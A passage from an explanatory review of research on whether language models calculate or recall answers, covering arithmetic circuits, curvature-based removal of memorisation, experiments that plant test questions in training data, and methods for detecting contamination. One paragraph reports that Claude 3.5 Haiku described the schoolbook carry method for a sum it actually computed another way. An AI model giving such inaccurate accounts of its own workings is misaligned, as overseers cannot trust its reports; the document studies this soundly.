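2. Add the two rotations. They come to 462.9 degrees, or 102.9 once a full turn is taken off, and that is the position of 2. The network does this without handling the angles themselves. It multiplies the stored values, using the rule cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. Here that gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22, the cosine of 102.9 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine.
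3. Compare the total with each possible answer by rotating back by that answer's angle and taking the cosine. The right answer brings the total back to zero degrees, where the cosine is 1, and every other answer scores less.
4. Do the same at another speed, for example with each number standing for two-sevenths of a turn, and add up the scores.

| Possible answer | Score at single speed | Score at double speed | Total |
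|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| **2** | **1.00** | **1.00** | **2.00** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

With only the first speed, the neighbours 1 and 3 score 62 per cent as much as the right answer. Adding the second speed reduces that to 20 per cent. With 113 numbers, the neighbours are much closer together, and at any one speed some wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The main network that Nanda and colleagues studied used five speeds, at 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times the basic one. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and no wrong answer would score more than about 2.6.

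To check this account, they deleted the five speeds from the network's output, and performance fell to chance. When they instead deleted everything except the five speeds, the network's loss, a measure of how bad its predictions are, fell by 70 per cent. The account covers every sum the network can receive, which makes it one of the most complete explanations of a trained network.

Even this network contains a table. The table stores 1,130 values, which give the position of each of the 113 numbers at each speed, and the network calculates 12,769 answers from them.

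For the first 1,400 passes of training, the network only memorised. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400 it built up the rotation method and relied on it increasingly to answer the training questions, although its scores barely changed. The test score rose sharply only after that, as the memorised answers faded. So for thousands of passes the network had both a store of answers and a working method, and nobody could have told this from its scores. Nanda and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, a training rule that keeps shrinking the parameters and so favours solutions that work with smaller ones. Their networks didn't generalise without it or some similar pressure, though the million-step run by Power and colleagues used no weight decay.

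A different training run can end in a different method for the same task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier studies got different circuits by changing the training settings, and proposes an abstract description that would cover them all. (A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out one task.)

### How a language model adds 36 and 59

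A language model's training text contains sums scattered among other material, and training does not strongly push the model towards a perfect method for adding. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024, adds two-digit numbers.

The model's basic units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each tends to respond to many unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a more readable substitute for part of the model, with 30 million units called features. A feature often responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number ending in 6. They traced which features strengthen which others to propose a route from question to answer, then tested it by suppressing or swapping features in the original model.

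"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" (2025) describes two parallel routes that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. One estimates the size of the sum, with features for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 leading to a feature for a sum near 92. The other tracks only last digits, with features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 leading to a feature for a sum ending in 5. The two results combine to give 95.

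The rough route doesn't have to be very accurate. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so any estimate less than five away from the true sum picks out the right one. The last-digit route works like a lookup table, and Lindsey and colleagues describe it as one. But it needs only 100 entries, while a table of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. The model looks up the last digit and combines it with the rough estimate to get the full answer.

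When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9, carry the 1, then add the tens. But they had not found that method inside the model. The reply probably reflects how people explain addition in the training text, so a model's account of its own method is weak evidence about whether it calculated or recalled an answer.

The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in places that don't look like sums. One was a list of citations in which the model had to predict the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. Retrieving a memorised citation would not explain this change, so at least part of the answer came from addition.

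A model can also recall and reason at the same time. The model correctly answered Austin when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Lindsey and colleagues found that it used two paths, one from Dallas to Texas to Austin and one directly from Dallas to Austin. When they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, the model answered Sacramento.

These experiments show that a mechanism affected the answer to a particular prompt, but not that the model uses the same mechanism for every sum or every capital. Lindsey and colleagues call their cases "existence proofs" and report that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The substitute network is also an imperfect copy and leaves out the parts of the model that determine which earlier words to draw on.

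### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how four open models, including two versions of Llama 3, do arithmetic. They ran a prompt such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the output of one part of the model with its output for another prompt, such as "21 + 17 =". If the answer 158 became much less likely, the part mattered. After averaging over many prompts, they found that about 200 neurons (1.5 per cent) in each of the later layers were enough to get the right answers.

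Most of these neurons followed a rule that a person could recognise. One responded to subtractions with results between 150 and 180 and made every number in that range a little more likely as the answer. Others responded when a number was even or fell in a certain range, or when the result left a certain remainder after division. No single neuron produced the correct answer, 158. Many neurons each made it a little more likely, and their combined effect was largest for that number. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use neither a robust algorithm nor memorised sums.

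Their main evidence comes from removing neurons. When they disabled all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the prompts that fitted the rule fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent, and fell less on other prompts. The drop was partial because other rules still contributed to the right answer. When they chose the neurons to suit each prompt, disabling 25 per layer brought one model's accuracy close to zero.

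The two accounts have a lot in common, since a rule about ranges gives an answer's rough size and a rule about remainders can give its last digit. They disagree mainly about how well these parts work together. Lindsey and colleagues describe two routes that together determine the answer, whereas Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered collection of rules that usually, but not always, produces the right one. Nikankin and colleagues also found that slightly more rules applied to the sums the model got wrong than to those it got right, but that they supported the correct answer less strongly.

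The study has a built-in bias, because the researchers located the neurons using only prompts that the model had answered correctly. They also defined the rules themselves and counted a neuron as following one if the match exceeded a threshold. The models process numbers up to about 1,000 as single symbols, and Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits*, trained a small transformer only on six-digit addition. It became accurate, and they reverse-engineered its algorithm. A transformer can therefore learn a proper method for adding long numbers, even if models trained on general text often don't.

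*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, July 2026) tested whether language models use the same neurons for a calculation when it is written in different forms. The researchers gave three Llama 3 models the same calculations as bare symbols, word problems and Python code. A small group of neurons mattered in all three forms. When a model got a calculation right in one form but wrong in another, they copied the activity of these neurons from the successful run into the failed one. For addition and subtraction, this corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures.

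The copied activity came from late layers, in a run that had already reached the right answer, so it may have included the answer itself. The experiment therefore doesn't prove that the model had the right method all along and failed to use it. It does show that the neurons aren't tied to one wording, as a stored string of text would be.

### Separating recitation from reasoning

A different line of work starts from text that a model has certainly stored. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025), Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to remove a model's ability to recite its training data, then checked which other abilities it had lost.

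One method for removing recitation from a model uses curvature, which is high in a given direction if the loss climbs steeply when the model's parameters are nudged that way. A small nudge in the wrong direction will spoil the recitation of a memorised passage. But different passages are sensitive to different directions, so these directions look almost flat when the curvature is averaged over a large body of text. Directions that the model uses for many kinds of text keep a high average. Deleting the flattest directions should therefore remove recitation first.

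Merullo and colleagues estimated the curvature from about 20 million tokens of text. In three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, they kept the components that made up the top 60 per cent of the total curvature and deleted the rest. They used a list of memorised passages to decide which layers to edit, but didn't need one to rank the components.

Given 64 tokens of a memorised passage, the model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9 per cent of cases before the edit and in 3.4 per cent afterwards. The edit's effect on other abilities varied widely.

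| Ability | Score after the edit, as a share of the score before |
|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 3 per cent |
| Completing famous historical quotations | 16 per cent |
| Mathematics, mostly arithmetic | 66–74 per cent |
| Recalling facts without a source | 74–86 per cent |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99 per cent |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106 per cent |

The model reasoned logically almost as well after the edit as before, and it did better on some tests. If it had been reciting stored answers to the logic questions from the same parts of the network, its scores should have collapsed along with its other recitations. The edit did cause some general harm, making the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

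The edited model got worse at arithmetic, but it could still choose the right steps and then miscalculate. In one word problem, Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The original and edited models wrote out the same steps, and both got 80 for Charleston and 160 for Toulouse. The original model then added 20 + 80 + 160 and got 260, while the edited model got 220.

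Merullo and colleagues point out that the deleted directions might have held delicate machinery for exact calculation rather than memorised sums. A model would use such machinery only when working with numbers. Low curvature shows that a model rarely uses a part, but a rarely used part could still perform calculations.

The results on facts in Goodfire's *Understanding memorization via loss curvature* support this caution. Recall of the least common kinds of fact, such as the names of companies' chief executives, fell by as much as 78 per cent, while recall of the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, even though a model has to store both. The method seems to separate what is widely used from what is narrowly used, which only partly matches the difference between calculating and retrieving. The paper presents its results as a spectrum from memorisation to logic,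 with arithmetic and facts in between, but the spectrum may reflect how widely something is used more than whether the model calculates or retrieves it.

The same edit reduced recall of memorised labels in an image network trained with 10 per cent of its labels randomised. Before the edit, the network gave the stored wrong label for 82 per cent of the mislabelled pictures. Afterwards it did so for 3.5 per cent, and the share it labelled correctly rose from 10.5 to 66.5 per cent. The network had learned enough to recognise most of these pictures, but the memorised labels had been overriding what it learned.

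In October 2026, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues tested the idea more precisely in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, using networks small enough to calculate the curvature of each layer exactly. They added 500 images of pure noise, with random labels, to CIFAR-10. When they kept only about 45 directions in the first layer, the network did nearly as well as before on real pictures but recognised fewer than 30 per cent of the noise images. No such cut worked in the last layer, because accuracy on the real and the noise images rose and fell together. The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature, and it was weaker in some layers if those data included mislabelled pictures. So the parts that memorise differ from the parts that generalise, but no single cut separates them in every case.

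In another of their experiments, a small transformer first learned to solve new problems of a certain type, then lost some of that ability as it memorised the problems in its training set. This is the reverse of what happened in the networks that memorised first and generalised later. Deleting the flat directions from one of the transformer's layers restored about half of the lost ability.

### Why "table or algorithm" is a poor choice

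Like most ordinary programs, a trained network usually mixes stored values with calculation, and researchers can't always tell how much of each it uses. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) found that rules of thumb described how models behaved when comparing measurements. It could not rule out exact calculation, and it warns that one model may contain both. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) reports that researchers have no unified account of how language models do arithmetic.

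It is useful to ask how many questions each stored item helps to answer. An entry in a table of subtractions answers one question. The neuron for results between 150 and 180 helps with about 26,000 subtractions, if all the numbers involved lie between 0 and 1,000. The table of last digits helps with additions of any size. Networks can store all three, but only the subtraction entry is useless on a new question.

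Nobody has yet inventoried a leading model this way. The studies of arithmetic cover models from 2024 or earlier, and mostly examine answers that the model gives immediately. Current models usually write out long working before they answer a hard question, and each line could mix recall and calculation differently. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) describes a method for splitting a model's parameters into small parts, only a few of which matter for any one input. If the method works on large models, it could help researchers identify the parts that serve a single question. For now, researchers can more directly measure how much stored test answers add to a score by planting those answers in the training data and measuring the difference.

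## How much does a score rise when the test was in the training data?

Researchers measure the exposure effect by comparing two models that differ only in whether they trained on the test. Nobody outside a company can do this for its commercial models, because it would require retraining them. Most experiments therefore use small models, or give a finished model some extra training.

The gains in these experiments range from zero to more than 50 percentage points. They depend on how often and how recently the model was trained on the test, how large the model is, and whether it must write an answer or only choose one.

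### Copies of a mathematics test

In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models on text containing from 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition maths problems. The test set has 5,000 problems with worked solutions, about 1.4 million tokens in all. The models came in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters, and each was trained on 20 tokens per parameter. The copies replaced ordinary web text, so a model given more copies didn't get more training overall. For the largest model, 100 copies made up about 2 per cent of the training text, and 3,162 copies made up nearly two-thirds.

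The models had to write out a solution, and a program checked the final answer. With up to about 10 copies of the test in the training data, they did roughly as badly as models trained without it. At around 100 copies, the scores rose sharply towards the maximum.

The researchers then tested models trained with up to 316 copies of the test on two altered versions of the questions. One version reworded each problem but kept its numbers, and the other kept the wording but changed the numbers and the answer. No model of any size got more than 0.04 per cent right, or two problems in 5,000, which is no better than a model that had not been trained on the test. The models had stored solutions to particular problems and learned no mathematics that they could use on a close variant.

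A few copies of the test hardly changed the scores, but even one copy lowered the models' loss on the test solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues used the five model sizes to estimate the lowest loss that training on the clean text could ever reach. The estimate was 3.594, which corresponds to giving the correct next token a probability of about 3 per cent. Almost every model trained on one copy of the test had a loss below that. The estimate is an extrapolation from five small models, so it is weak evidence about what a large model could learn from clean text. But the result shows that a model can store something about a test from too few copies to raise its score much.

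Scores can also be wrong because of marking errors. The study found that a widely used marking program gave the benchmark's own reference solutions only about 70 per cent because of a bug, which the program's developers fixed in August 2025.

### Why long solutions break down

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it gives every possible token a probability. A setting called the temperature controls how it picks one. At temperature 0 it always takes the most probable token. At temperature 1 it draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and at settings in between it favours the likely tokens more strongly than at temperature 1.

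Suppose a model has memorised a solution well enough to give each correct token a probability of 99 per cent. At temperature 0, it reproduces the solution perfectly. At temperature 1, it has a 1 per cent chance of departing from the stored text at each token. Its chance of reproducing 100 tokens exactly is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent, and for 400 tokens the chance is about 2 per cent. A model that understands the mathematics can often recover from an odd choice of word, but one that has only the stored text may be unable to continue.

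The contaminated models' scores followed this pattern, holding steady up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then falling quickly. At temperature 1, models that had seen 1,000 copies scored about a fortieth of their score at temperature 0, which put them level with models that had seen none. Accuracy fell more on problems with longer solutions. When the largest model had seen 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut its accuracy by about 45 per cent on problems with solutions of up to 100 tokens, and by almost 100 per cent at 400 tokens.

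In practice the risk isn't the same at every token. The further a model gets into a stored solution, the more text it has to identify which solution it is reciting, so the next token usually becomes easier. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss on token number t roughly follows

E + A × t^(−α),

where E is the part that never goes away and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability, so adding up the losses gives the chance of reproducing a whole solution of T tokens:

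P(T) ≈ exp[−E(T − 1) − A(T^(1−α) − 1)/(1 − α)].

The examples below use values chosen so that each model has the same chance of completing 100 tokens. The last column gives the length of the longest solution in MATH.

| How the loss behaves | 100 tokens | 400 tokens | 1,949 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.01 (E = 0.01, A = 0) | 37% | 2% | 3 in a billion |
| Shrinks slowly (E = 0, A = 0.055, α = 0.5) | 37% | 12% | 0.9% |
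| Shrinks fast (E = 0, A = 1, α = 2) | 37% | 37% | 37% |

When the loss shrinks fast enough, a model that gets through the opening of a solution will probably reach the end, however long the solution is. Schaeffer and colleagues call this "deterministic lock-in". Raising the temperature in effect lowers α, so it can cause a model that would have finished the solution to eventually go wrong.

They describe high temperature as a "truth serum" for contamination. That seems too strong, because random choices can also cause mistakes when a model is working out an answer. The scores of their barely contaminated models roughly halved between temperatures 0 and 1, though they were tiny to begin with.

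### Choosing an answer takes fewer copies

A model taking a multiple-choice test only has to give the right option a slightly higher probability than the others, not recite anything. It can learn to do this from a few copies of the test.

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, planted questions from seven multiple-choice benchmarks in the training data, some 4 times, some 12 times and some up to 144 times, and held out 10,000 others. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52 per cent on the held-out questions, 68 per cent on those planted 4 times, 82 per cent on those planted 12 times and 95 per cent on those planted 144 times. A model with 350 million parameters gained 11 percentage points from 4 copies. In the MATH experiment, where the largest model was about that size, 10 copies had barely improved scores on written solutions.

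Larger models gained more from a few copies of the test in their training data. Four copies raised the score of a model with 124 million parameters by 6 points and the score of the one with 1.6 billion by 16 points.

Even one copy of a test question in the training data can raise a model's score. In *Hubble* (2025), Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, inserting each test question a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single copy raised accuracy on three of the benchmarks: PopQA, which asks short factual questions, and HellaSwag and PIQA, which test common sense. All the inserted material, which also included book passages and biographies, made up only 0.08 per cent of the training text.

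### Dilution and forgetting

The same number of copies raises a score less when the model trains on more text. Bordt and colleagues put 12 copies of some questions in the training text of a model with 124 million parameters. When the model trained on 40 tokens per parameter, it scored 18 points higher on those questions than on unseen ones. When it trained on 300 tokens per parameter, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. Wei and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared 100 billion tokens of training text with 500 billion.

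The main reason is that models forget. Bordt and colleagues planted questions only in an early part of the small model's training, then continued training it on fresh text. After about 12.5 billion more tokens, the model did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on ones it had never seen. They repeated the experiment with the open model OLMo-7B, adding four copies of each question from four benchmarks partway through its training. Its average score rose by 17 points. After 13 per cent of the remaining training, the model had lost 87 per cent of that gain, leaving about 2 points.

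Fresh text was important. When the small model kept rereading the same 100 million tokens instead, it never completely forgot the questions.

Weight decay helps explain the forgetting. Each training step multiplies the existing parameters by a number slightly below 1 and then adds an update. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, that number is 0.99997. After 100,000 more steps, only about 5 per cent of an update's direct contribution remains. Bordt and colleagues found that their model forgot even faster. From the published training settings, they estimated that OLMo-7B had probably forgotten the first 40 per cent of its training data, and Llama 3 405B the first 10 per cent. These estimates are rough because early data can also affect a model by changing what it learns later.

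The timing of a leak therefore matters. Wei and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion parameters did not retain material they planted only in the first quarter of its training. It retained material planted only in the last quarter better than the same material spread throughout. Bordt and colleagues instead found that questions spread evenly through training had more effect than those that happened to cluster near the end. Both studies found that early exposure had the least effect.

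Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that fresh text also dilutes the effect of written solutions in the training data. More training improved clean models' predictions of the MATH solutions but worsened those of heavily contaminated models. Extra training began to worsen predictions at 32 copies for the smallest model and at 1 copy for a model with 93 million parameters.

They also fine-tuned the models on MATH's separate training set, meaning they trained them further on this smaller, chosen set of examples. This would normally improve results on the test, and it did for models whose earlier training data contained fewer than 10 copies of the test. At 10 copies it made no difference, and above that it made the models worse at predicting the test solutions.

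The models still learned from the practice problems. Fine-tuning improved their predictions on problems with new numbers in 14 of 17 cases. The heavily contaminated models did worse on the original test because forgetting stored solutions hurt their results more than learning mathematics helped. A developer who saw only that test would conclude that the practice had done harm.

### A fact that no model could work out

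In an ordinary test, a model may have seen the answer, worked it out, or done some of both. Singh (2026), in *LeakScale*, used tasks whose answers a model cannot work out. Each task describes a short program with one value missing. For example, the program might select the records whose value is at least some threshold, with 3, 5, 7 and 9 as the possible thresholds. The task also includes a meaningless key. A private list pairs that key with one of the four values, and nothing in the task indicates which one.

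The model picks one of four values, and a fixed program puts it into finished code. Singh had already run all four versions on hidden data to make sure that only one matched the required output every time. Since the model writes no code, programming skill doesn't help. A model that hasn't seen the list can only guess, and will be right a quarter of the time.

Singh created 2,048 of these tasks, half in Python and half in SQL, a language for querying databases. For each language, Singh trained two add-on adapters for each of two existing models. One was trained on the pairs for half of the tasks and the other on the pairs for the rest. Each task therefore has one score from an adapter trained on its answer and one from an adapter that wasn't. Each pair appeared 64 times in an adapter's training, half of those times in the full task and half in a bare request to look up the key.

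Singh then tested the adapters on the original tasks and on two altered versions, one with the task reworded and the other with parts of the data renamed. For example, a field called "value" might become "metric".

| Model and language | Score without exposure | Score with exposure | Gain in points | Gain when reworded | Gain when renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.83% | 28.05% | 3.22 | 3.21 | 3.28 |
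| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.65% | 31.85% | 7.20 | 7.50 | 2.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.01% | 35.67% | 10.66 | 10.31 | 5.60 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 24.98% | 29.24% | 4.26 | 4.09 | 4.51 |

All twelve gains are too large to be explained by which tasks happened to be chosen. Rewording hardly affected them. Renaming cut two of them by about half or more and left the other two intact.

The gains are small given 64 repetitions. If a model either recalls a value or guesses among four options, its score rises by three-quarters of a point for every per cent of the pairs it recalls. On that assumption, the models recalled between 4 and 14 per cent of the pairs.

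The size of the effect also depends on choices that another researcher might make differently. Singh applied the adapters at scales of 0.28 to 0.44, where 0 switches them off, and trained each adapter only once. The experiment gives good evidence that exposure caused the gains, but researchers can't correct a score on another benchmark by subtracting these figures.

### Why rewording removed one gain and not the other

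Rewording the questions removed the entire gain on MATH but made almost no difference in *LeakScale*. The two experiments differ in several ways.

| | Schaeffer and colleagues | Singh |
|---|---|---|
| What the model had to recall | A worked solution of 15 to 1,949 tokens | Which of four values goes with a key |
| What the reworded version kept | The numbers and the logic | The key and the four values |
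| Model size | 34 to 344 million parameters | 7 and 31 billion parameters |
| When the model saw the test | Throughout its training from scratch | In extra training after the model was finished |
| Score without exposure | Almost zero | About 25 per cent, by guessing |

The most important difference is probably that the rewording in *LeakScale* kept the cue for the stored answer. A model needs only the key to find the stored value, and Singh changed the text around each key without changing the key or its value. A MATH problem has no key apart from its own wording, so rewording it removes the cue that the model had learned to continue from. Changing the numbers goes further, because it makes the stored answer wrong. *LeakScale* has no equivalent of that change. If Singh had reassigned the keys to different values, the exposed models would probably have scored below 25 per cent.

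How much the score rises also depends on the form of the answer. A slight preference for the right answer is enough to raise a model's score on a four-option multiple-choice test, but it isn't enough for the model to produce a correct solution several hundred tokens long.

*Hubble* produced both results in the same models, which is some evidence that size and timing are not the whole explanation. Wei and colleagues trained models on several paraphrases of each text instead of exact copies. After training on paraphrased biographies of invented people, the models could answer newly worded questions about those people's details. When the question gave only the person's name, the 8-billion-parameter model did better after heavy exposure to paraphrases than after equal exposure to exact copies. But training on paraphrased questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, did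 not enable the models to answer the originals.

A biography links a name to a university or a birthplace, and the name stays the same in any paraphrase, as the key does in *LeakScale*. An exam question usually has no such fixed term for a model to link to the answer.

Training on a question can even lower a model's score on an altered version of it. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, asks what a word such as "it" refers to in pairs of nearly identical sentences with different answers. An example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large" and the same sentence with "small" in place of "large". Models trained on one sentence of a pair did worse on the other than on sentences unrelated to anything they had seen.

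### What reworded questions can miss

Model size may still matter, because a larger model has more ability for the leaked material to build on. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to study training examples that pose the same problem as a test question in different words. For instance, one benchmark question asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and the training data of the open model Olmo 3 contains other functions that do this.

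Researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on half of MuSR, a benchmark of reasoning problems, and tested it on both halves. Before fine-tuning, it scored 66 per cent. After training on exact copies of the questions, it scored 88 per cent on the half it had seen and 87 per cent on the half it hadn't. After training on rewritten versions, it scored about 86 per cent on each half. Stored answers to particular questions can't explain the gain on the unseen half. But the model did no better on TrueDetective, a benchmark of similar problems, so it may have learned only how to handle MuSR-type questions, which the researchers call "shallow generalization". Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective both before and after fine-tuning, so the comparison wouldn't reveal a small improvement in reasoning.

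The model had trained on solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and may have learned a better method from them. That would be useful even if the method applies only to a narrow range of problems.

In a more realistic test, Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 examples that included four rewritten versions of each question from one half of MuSR. They had estimated from Olmo 3's data that such duplicates occur naturally at roughly this rate. After ten passes through the training set, the models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the unseen half of MuSR than models trained without the duplicates. For Olmo 3, about half of the difference arose because the model trained without duplicates had got worse since its fifth pass.

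Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, measured how well rewording test questions detects a known leak. They used results from versions of Llama 2 7B that other researchers had fine-tuned on test questions. For each version, they subtracted the score on the reworded questions from the score on the originals. Because rewording can make a question harder for any model, they then subtracted the same gap for a model that hadn't been trained on the questions.

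| What the model trained on | Extra gap between original and reworded questions |
|---|---|
| The benchmark's separate training questions | −1.2 points |
| The test questions, one pass | +6.2 points |
| The test questions, standard setting | +18.7 points |
| The test questions, higher learning rate | +22.6 points |
| Reworded test questions | −9.1 points |

The gap grew with exposure, so much of these models' gain depended on the original wording. But the check failed completely for the models in the last row. They had memorised the reworded questions and scored relatively well on them, so they appeared less contaminated than a model that had never seen the test. Xiao and Cheng detected the contamination only by adding newly written questions of the same kind. After the same correction, the models scored about 33 points lower on the new questions than on the reworded ones.

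A large drop in score on reworded questions, after allowing for any change in difficulty, is good evidence that the original score depended on the original wording. An unchanged score doesn't rule out exposure, because the model may have stored something that the rewording kept, or may have trained on a reworded copy. It is safer to change the parts of a question that determine its answer, and to add new questions. Even new questions can inflate a model's score if they closely follow the pattern of the leaked ones, so Spiesberger and colleagues also recommend a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance.

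### A question in the data is not a measured effect

A developer who finds a test question in the training data knows that the model could have stored the answer. The developer doesn't know whether the model did store it, has since forgotten it, or would have answered correctly anyway. Spiesberger and colleagues found a duplicate of every question in MBPP, a programming benchmark, but could not tell from this how much the duplicates had raised Olmo 3's score. When they fine-tuned it on new duplicates, the effect varied from one benchmark to another. Rewritten versions added about 20 points on MuSR and 7 to 9 on MBPP, but had little effect or did harm on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. (The ZebraLogic result is hard to interpret, since Olmo 3 had already trained on about half of that test.)

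*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) proposes a simple correction called the "Anti-Hack score", which marks every leaked question wrong and leaves the total number of questions unchanged. Suppose a test has 100 questions, of which 20 leaked, and a model gets 18 of those and 60 of the other 80 right. Its reported score is 78 per cent and its Anti-Hack score is 60 per cent. But if the model could have answered the leaked questions as well as the others, it would have got 15 of them right without the leak, so the leak added only 3 points of the 18 that the Anti-Hack score removes.

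That estimate has its own weakness, because leaked questions may be easier than the rest. Famous problems are more likely to appear on the web and to have well-known methods. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) controls for this difference in an experiment. It plants 200 questions in the training data of a model with 160 million parameters and keeps 200 others out. It also trains a clean twin without the planted questions, from the same starting point and on the same background text in the same order. If the clean twin also scores higher on the first 200 questions, they are easier, and the experiment subtracts the twin's gap from the first model's.

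The same work separates the effect of a leak from the chance of noticing it. An auditor who checks a larger share of leaked questions is more likely to notice that a model has seen them, but this doesn't change what the model learned or how much its score rose.

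## How can researchers tell whether a model has seen the test?

Researchers who plant test questions in a model's training data know what the model has seen. Most companies don't publish their training data, so anyone who checks a commercial model has to infer from other signs whether test questions leaked into it. The methods for doing this need different kinds of access, and each can miss some leaks.

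| Method | What the researcher needs | A leak it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Search for matching word sequences | The training data | A paraphrase or translation of the test |
| Look for unusually high probabilities | The probability that the model gives each token of the test | A translation of the test |
| Compare the published order of the questions with shuffled orders | The same probabilities | A copy with the questions in another order |
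| Measure how much repeated answers vary | Many sampled answers | Questions that the model learned from but can't recite |
| Remove part of a question and ask for it back | Sampled text | Answers stored without the question's exact wording |

### Searching the training data

The most direct method is to search the training data for the test. *No Memorization, No Detection* (Sela, 2026) traces the method's large-scale use to a 2020 audit of GPT-3, which looked for runs of 13 words that occurred in both the test and the training data. A match that long is good evidence that the model had a chance to store the question. But the search will usually miss a paraphrased question, because changing every thirteenth word is enough to leave no match.

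Outsiders sometimes search the web instead. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) searched for 513 questions from MMLU, the 57-subject exam. They flagged the 13.8 per cent of questions for which the top search results contained the correct answer and more than 30 per cent of the question's eight-word sequences. But a web search can't establish what a company trained its model on, and it misses reworded copies.

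Translating test questions hides them from searches for matching text but keeps their content. Abbas, Shammaa and Awad (2026), in *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation*, fine-tuned four small open models on MMLU test questions in Arabic and then tested them on the English originals. All four scored 3 to 11 percentage points higher than versions that had not seen the translations. Some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the leaked content, because the comparison versions received no substitute Arabic questions.

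### Unusually high probabilities

Training a model on a question usually raises the probability it gives to the question's wording. The simplest check averages the log probabilities of all the tokens in the question. However, most tokens are easy to predict in any text, so the average can hide the few that help show whether the model has seen the question. Min-K% Prob, which Shi and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the log probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens, such as the least likely 20%.

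Suppose a question has ten tokens, and the two least likely are a name and a number. A model that has never been trained on the question might give them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.004, whose natural logarithms average −6.2. After training on the question, it might give them 0.05 and 0.08, which raises the average to −2.8. The researcher flags the question if the average is above some threshold.

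That threshold is hard to set. A question made of stock phrases will have high probabilities even if the model has never seen it. Abbas and colleagues cite work in which the results for seen and unseen text overlapped so much in modern models that researchers had trouble separating them. Many companies also withhold the probabilities. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), this rules out the method for most models that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts over the internet.

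Abbas and colleagues tested a later version, Min-K%++, on the models they had trained on Arabic questions. They measured how often it ranked a leaked question above a clean one, which would happen half the time by chance. On MMLU it did so only 33 to 44 per cent of the time, although the leak had raised the models' scores.

They then asked each question in English, Arabic and French and counted how often a model gave the same answer in all three. Random guessing would produce agreement on one question in 16. For the model Qwen3 1.7B, agreement rose from 9 per cent to 80 per cent after it trained on half of the translated questions. But a model that knows the answer would also agree across languages, and Mistral 7B, whose score rose most, showed only a modest change in agreement.

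### A preference for the published order

A researcher who finds high probabilities usually can't calculate how often an uncontaminated model would produce them. In 2024, Oren, Meister and colleagues proposed a test that avoids this problem by using the order of the questions. Sela singles it out for its formal guarantee against false positives.

Many benchmarks list their questions in an arbitrary order. A model that has never seen the list has no reason to prefer that order to any other, while a model that trained on the file may have learned that question 18 follows question 17. The test has three steps:

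1. Join the questions in their published order and calculate the probability that the model gives to the whole text.
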